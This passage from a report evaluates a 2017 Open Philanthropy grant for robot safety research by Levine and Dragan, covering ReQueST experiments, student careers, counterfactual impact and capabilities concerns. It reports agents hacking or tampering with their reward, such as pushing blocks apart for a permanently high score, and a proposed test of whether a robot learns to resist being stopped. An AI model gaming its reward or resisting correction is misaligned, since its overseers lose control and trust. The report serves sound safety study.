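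The reward model turns its predictions into a score. In one experiment, a good state scored 1, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10. If the networks gave a state an 80% chance of being good, a 10% chance of being neutral and a 10% chance of being unsafe, its score would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. That is lower than the 0 for a state certain to be neutral, so the planner would choose the neutral state.

That experiment took place on a flat map with a goal and a trap. The agent started training in the lower left corner, far from the trap, but started the test in the upper right, close to it. Reddy and colleagues gave the system a few demonstrations of reaching the goal, from which the reward model wrongly predicted higher rewards even further up and to the right. The high-reward questions soon covered those places, and the user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before anyone deployed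 the agent. The final reward model classified 100% of unsafe states correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. With two comparison methods, the user labelled only places the agent had visited, and the agents failed 75% of the time.

The test behind these figures strongly favoured ReQueST. The researchers hand-coded the rules of movement and let the system ask about any point on the map. They describe the set-up as a sanity check. When they tested the agent from its training position instead, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods. It also did no better at recognising handwritten digits when the training and test sets contained the same kinds of digits.

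Results from a car-racing video game provide stronger evidence. The training and test conditions were identical, and ReQueST had to learn its model of the game from images, yet it still beat both comparison methods. The low-reward questions helped most because they showed the car leaving the road. But in every experiment, the "user" was a program that already knew the right labels.

### A later test with real people

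*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the program with paid contractors. Levine and Dragan were not involved. Twenty people each spent eight hours exploring a simulated arena with three apples to produce data for the system's generative model. Contractors then spent ten hours in total watching short clips generated by the model and drawing curves to show how good each moment was.

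In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and the contractors caused all of them while exploring. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to, but it became better at the task, eating all three apples while the ReQueST agent ate two on average.

Another version tested whether an agent would tamper with its own reward. The reward depended on the distance between two blocks, which the agent was supposed to leave alone. The standard agent pushed them apart, received a permanently high reward and barely performed the task. Only the ReQueST agents learned to collect apples. Rahtz and colleagues ran into reward misspecification themselves. They had asked people to rate how close the agent was to an apple. The best strategy would have been to stand beside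 one forever, so they had to write an extra reward for eating it.

ReQueST depends on people recognising danger in time, and some dangers give little warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which is much like the fragile-object experiment that Levine and Dragan had suggested. Rahtz's team left tests on real robots to future work, but the kitchen experiment in *Asking Smarter Questions* has since tried a related idea on a physical arm.

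### Other work from the two laboratories

Russell lists several more papers by Levine or Dragan as CHAI outputs. *Adversarial Policies*, which Levine wrote with Adam Gleave, Russell and others, showed a serious weakness in trained agents that had looked robust in other tests. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, by Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Dragan, described many ways of learning from people in one mathematical framework. Dragan also worked with Andreea Bobu and others on robots that learn from demonstrations and physical corrections when the person's real objective is not among those the robot considers. This work is relevant to the proposal's plan to guide robots by hand, and may be the closest match to it in CHAI's list.

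Other papers from these years, such as Singh and colleagues' work on robot learning without hand-written rewards, had similar themes, but that doesn't show that the grant funded them.

### The results against the proposal

None of the proposal's four questions received a full answer in this work.

| Question | Result | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How far do robots abuse simple instructions while learning in the real world? | No published result found | Reward hacking in simulation, in ReQueST and its later test by Rahtz and colleagues |
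| What new problems appear? | Partly answered | People's false beliefs can mislead reward learning, and agents that seem robust can fail badly. Neither finding came from lifelong learning on robots |
| How well do remedies work? | Partly answered | ReQueST in simulation, and two small Lunar Lander studies with people |
| How visible are the problems? | Partly answered | ReQueST's high-reward questions reveal errors before deployment, in simulation |

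The joint papers are mostly about remedies. None of them reports the long-running study of reward hacking on real robots that was central to the proposal, or an experiment on whether a robot learns to avoid being stopped. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) lists neither among CHAI's publications from mid-2020 to the end of 2021. That list does not cover everything from Levine's laboratory, so an obscure or unpublished study could exist. The terms of the grant would have allowed Levine and Dragan to drop the plan.

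Levine's group continued to train robots with people involved. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which aims at skilled manipulation, names the AI Institute, the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation as funders. Measurements of reward hacking with a robot arm come from other teams, such as the one that ran the *CriticHack* experiments in 2026.

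## What became of the people, and how such a grant can be judged

Open Philanthropy also wanted the 2017 grant to draw leading researchers into AI safety and build a pipeline of younger ones. The grant could have done that even if the planned robot experiments never took place. The researchers' later careers alone are weak evidence that it did, because strong professors and students at Berkeley tend to do well whoever funds them.

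### Dragan and Levine since the grant

Dragan later became Director of AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, according to the profile *Anca Dragan* by FAR AI, a research organisation. The profile also lists her as an associate professor at Berkeley. Her publications at DeepMind concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) summarised the laboratory's recent safety research, and *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) described how the company was preparing for the risks.

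By September 2026 the DeepMind Institute, which publishes the company's essays on AGI, had put out another piece by Rohin Shah and Dragan. They argue that reading an AI system's written reasoning lets people watch for scheming and deception, and that developers must try to keep this possible. In 2017 Levine and Dragan had similarly proposed that a robot should show its user the predicted result of a plan before carrying it out.

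Levine also kept his post at Berkeley, but his outside work is on making robots more capable. He co-founded Physical Intelligence, which launched in 2024, according to his RoboBusiness conference biography. The company develops foundation models for robots, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The seven topics listed for Levine's interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast included deployment, simulation and Chinese competition, but none was about safety. The Peterman Post's 2026 interview, *Sergey Levine*, covers similar ground. The interviews are weak evidence, because interviewers choose their own questions.

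Levine's current work bears on the proposal in one respect. In *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, Heater (2026) reports that Levine wants robots that improve from real-world experience and cope with unusual situations. In 2017, Levine and Dragan were worried about this same kind of robot, one that keeps learning on the job. A company has commercial reasons to stop its robots from breaking things, so some of its ordinary engineering will make them safer. But a robot that handles rare situations well can still pursue the wrong objective.

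One of the two professors now directs safety work at Google DeepMind, a leading AI company. This success also has a drawback for the field Open Philanthropy wanted to build. Dewey had thought that the field lacked professors who could host students, and a senior job at the company presumably leaves less time for that.

### The students

Open Philanthropy does not name the four students on its grant page. Several young researchers have documented ties to Levine or Dragan, but that does not mean they were among the four.

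Andreea Bobu's career is close to what Open Philanthropy hoped for. According to Bobu's CV, she began a PhD under Dragan in 2017 and finished in 2023 with a thesis called *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*. A robot's representation is the set of features it uses to describe a task. A robot with no feature for the distance between a cup and a laptop cannot learn that its owner wants coffee kept away from the laptop. Bobu spent a year at the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, then became an assistant professor at MIT in autumn 2024.

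Bobu's earliest doctoral paper, at a 2018 workshop, was about adapting machine learning systems to data that keep changing. Later that year she and Dragan published one on robots that learn from people whose real objective the robot has not considered. She therefore moved towards the proposal's subject during the first year or so of the grant. She also presented this work at CHAI in 2018, so the centre may have influenced her as much as the grant did.

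Bobu's funding is equally hard to determine. She was a finalist for fellowships from Microsoft, Google and IBM in 2018 and 2019, and won a two-year fellowship from Apple in 2021. Before that, Dragan's research grants may well have paid for some of Bobu's time. The 2017 grant is one of several possible sources, and Bobu does not say who paid.

Bobu also mentored six younger researchers at Berkeley, according to her CV. By April 2024, two were studying for PhDs, two were studying for master's degrees, one worked at Tesla, and one was still an undergraduate. Under a broad definition of AI safety, a funder could count Bobu and the people she mentored as growth in the field. A stricter judge could count them all as roboticists, since Bobu describes her interests as robotics, machine learning and mathematical human modelling, and her CV does not contain the phrase "AI safety".

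Dylan Hadfield-Menell is easier to classify. Dragan and Russell co-supervised his 2021 thesis, and he now leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, which studies how people and AI systems interact, including how the systems learn what people value. Open Philanthropy supported the group in March 2024 and later recommended another $30,000 over three years. A grantee's student had become a grantee himself, which is roughly how a pipeline should work. But Hadfield-Menell was already the first author of *Inverse Reward Design* when Open Philanthropy recommended the 2017 grant, so the grant did not start his interest in misspecified objectives.

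The grant may still have helped to pay him. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell acknowledges ten sources of support, including Open Philanthropy. Two students close to the professors, Hadfield-Menell and Janner, therefore name the funder in their theses, and Hadfield-Menell's appeared within the grant period. He lists CHAI separately, which suggests that some Open Philanthropy money reached him outside CHAI. That money could plausibly have come from the 2017 grant, but he does not identify the grant.

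Adam Gleave, who wrote *Adversarial Policies* with Levine and others, also had overlapping ties. *Our People*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), lists him as an alumnus who was a PhD student from 2017 to 2023 and worked on how to specify rewards. He founded FAR AI, which does research and runs events and programmes to build the field. CHAI could take at least as much credit for his work as Levine could. Siddharth Reddy has the closest link to the project because he wrote three papers with both professors, but those papers list other funders.

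The grant almost certainly did not bring Bobu, Gleave or Hadfield-Menell to Berkeley. American PhD programmes usually admit students in the spring and start in late summer. Bobu and Gleave both began in 2017, so they had almost certainly chosen Berkeley before Open Philanthropy recommended the grant that October, and Hadfield-Menell was already there. The grant could still have given any of them more time or a different topic. Students who arrived in 2018 or 2019 and chose the subject because Levine or Dragan had money for it would be better evidence of the grant's effect.

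### What would have happened without the grant

Dragan was already working on the problem before the grant. In *What to optimize for*, the abstract of a July 2025 talk, she traces her interest to an intuition from graduate school that deciding what a system should optimise is a deeper and harder question than how to optimise it. She writes that this became a central pursuit once she joined the faculty. The older record supports this retrospective account, as she was a co-investigator at CHAI from 2016 and had already worked on *Inverse Reward Design*. The grant could expand her existing safety research and may have strengthened her case for later jobs.

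Levine is a better test. He had joined Berkeley only in autumn 2016, and a professor's direction is probably easier to influence while the laboratory is new. His best-known robotics project before the grant taught robot arms to pick up objects. During the grant, he co-wrote the three papers with Reddy and Dragan, and *Adversarial Policies*. Since then, his group's work on skilled manipulation and his company have both focused mainly on what robots can do. If the grant moved him towards safety research, the move looks partial and perhaps temporary.

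The grant may have contributed less even to the work done during it than the dates suggest, because the first joint paper appeared so soon after the grant began that Levine and Dragan had probably started the work earlier. On the other hand, a few projects are a small sample of a productive laboratory's work. A fairer test would be to sort all of Levine's papers since his 2014 PhD by subject, preferably using readers who don't know when each paper came out, and see whether the share on safety rose after 2017. It would also help to compare him with similar roboticists who received no such grant, since interest in AI safety was growing anyway.

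The answer greatly affects the price of what Open Philanthropy bought. Four students for four years is 16 student-years. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole grant went on students and that some share of their safety work would have happened without it.

| Share that would have happened anyway | Additional student-years | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | about $91,000 |
| Half | 8 | about $181,000 |
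| Three quarters | 4 | about $363,000 |

The shares are invented, and the calculation ignores the professors' time and the quality of the work. It also treats money as wasted if another funder would have paid for the same thing. But the professors could have spent the other funder's money on something else. That might have been more safety research, but in a robot-learning laboratory it could just as easily have been research on grasping objects.

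### How Open Philanthropy assessed similar grants

Open Philanthropy had recently tried to answer similar questions about another set of grants. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, requested research proposals on making AI robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, and FLI funded 37 projects. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the results after a year and a half.

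Open Philanthropy asked how its involvement had affected the selection, how good the best, average and marginal projects were, whether the field had grown as expected, and which projects were funded only because of its contribution. It admitted that the grant was somewhat hard to assess because the main aim was to develop a field. FLI reported that grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy did not claim credit for these. It thought its money had probably added relatively little to such benefits, because FLI would have run the competition anyway.

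To isolate its own effect, Open Philanthropy looked at the projects that FLI would have rejected with a smaller budget. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to recommend its grant. Based on their first-year reports, six of these seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by making other grants smaller, so Open Philanthropy's effect was still uncertain. Open Philanthropy also credited its adviser Dario Amodei with getting ten proposals into the second round of review, and four of those received grants.

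This method is much better than counting papers, but it is harder to apply to the 2017 grant because Levine and Dragan had a single project and no ranked list of what they would have cut with less money. An assessor would have to ask them which students they would not have hired and which experiments they would have dropped. They might not know, and they would have an obvious interest in the answer.

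The FLI review had weaknesses of its own. Dewey, whose judgments of the projects appear in it, had helped FLI run the competition. He thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly. But he had low confidence in these judgments because nobody at Open Philanthropy had evaluated the projects in depth. The review mostly leaves projects unnamed to protect reputations, so outsiders cannot check the verdicts.

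Some of the possible benefits were too indirect to measure. For example, Russell argued for similar language in a call for proposals from the National Science Foundation, a US government funder with a far larger budget. Open Philanthropy did not know whether FLI's competition had helped bring that about, but if it had, that could matter more than most of the individual projects.

Six months before recommending the grant to Levine and Dragan, Open Philanthropy wrote in the review that it had become more worried about proposals that address AI safety in name while the researchers continue the work they would have done anyway. Their proposal does fairly well by this standard. It includes giving a robot a deliberately flawed reward and repeatedly stopping a robot to see whether it learns to resist, which researchers who only wanted better robots would be unlikely to do. The joint papers are harder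 to judge. The one on sharing control of a drone could have come from a laboratory with no interest in AI safety, and several of the funders it names support ordinary engineering research.

But similarity to earlier work doesn't prove relabelling. Dewey had noticed that academics at Open Philanthropy's workshop explored ideas close to their existing fields, but from an angle nearer to what he thought alignment might require. ReQueST is a reasonable example, since it applies standard reinforcement learning tools to reward hacking.

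Open Philanthropy also reviewed its wider AI portfolio in 2017. Karnofsky described the review as an internal discussion of impact, lessons and expectations across a broad set of grants, and said the funder might publish a summary later. The review came too early to reveal much about Levine and Dragan's grant, which was less than three months old at the end of the year. Karnofsky planned more reviews for 2018. His examples of early hints of impact came from criminal justice and farm animal welfare. They included an Illinois law that a state body expected to reduce the prison population by 4,000, and there was no comparable figure for AI safety.

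The 2025 gift to Dragan's laboratory is decent evidence that Open Philanthropy still thought well of it, since funders don't usually return to people who disappointed them. But the gift may not reflect a judgment of the 2017 grant. It came more than seven years later, when Dragan had a senior safety role at Google DeepMind, and the funder could have valued her recent research without considering the old project. Open Philanthropy's page for the gift describes only the laboratory's subject and leadership, not what the 2017 money achieved. The absence of a similar gift to Levine is weaker evidence of disappointment, because he may never have asked for one.

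### The objection about capabilities

Some people who worry about advanced AI would object to the grant even if all the safety research had gone well. Levine and Dragan expected to build robots with more complex abilities in order to study them. The same methods, and the students who learned them, could help companies build more capable AI. Levine's later career illustrates this concern, although it would be a stretch to attribute a company founded in 2024 to a 2017 safety grant.

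At Dewey's 2017 talk, someone asked the related question of whether it was possible or desirable to slow AI down until safety research had matured. He replied that Open Philanthropy had no good way to affect the speed of AI development, given how much money and pressure was behind it. He also doubted that capabilities and safety were two separate technologies in a race. In his experience, researchers needed "a certain amount of capability" to do much of the safety work. This point also applies to Levine and Dragan's project, though he was not discussing it, because researchers cannot test whether a robot learns to avoid being stopped unless the robot can learn.

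This justifies only as much capability as the experiment needs. Hadfield-Menell gives two reasons in his thesis to care about any capability beyond that. More capable systems are more likely to end up in settings where they can do serious harm, and they are better at exploiting the gap between their objective and the one their designers intended. On that view, a laboratory that improves its robots faster than its understanding of their objectives makes the original problem worse.

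The better defence of the grant is that the same amount of work adds proportionally more to a small field than to a large one. Suppose 100 people worked on AI safety and 10,000 on making AI more capable. Four students whose work helped both equally would add 4% to the first group and 0.04% to the second. These numbers are also invented, but AI safety was certainly the much smaller field in 2017, and Dewey said that few other funders had moved into it over the previous year. The argument fails if the students' work helps capabilities far more than safety, or if most of them soon leave for ordinary robotics.

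Open Philanthropy could have reduced the risk by paying only for experiments with little use outside safety, such as those on flawed rewards and human correction. Instead, it let the professors change direction, which probably made the grant more attractive to them and left them to decide how to balance safety and capabilities.
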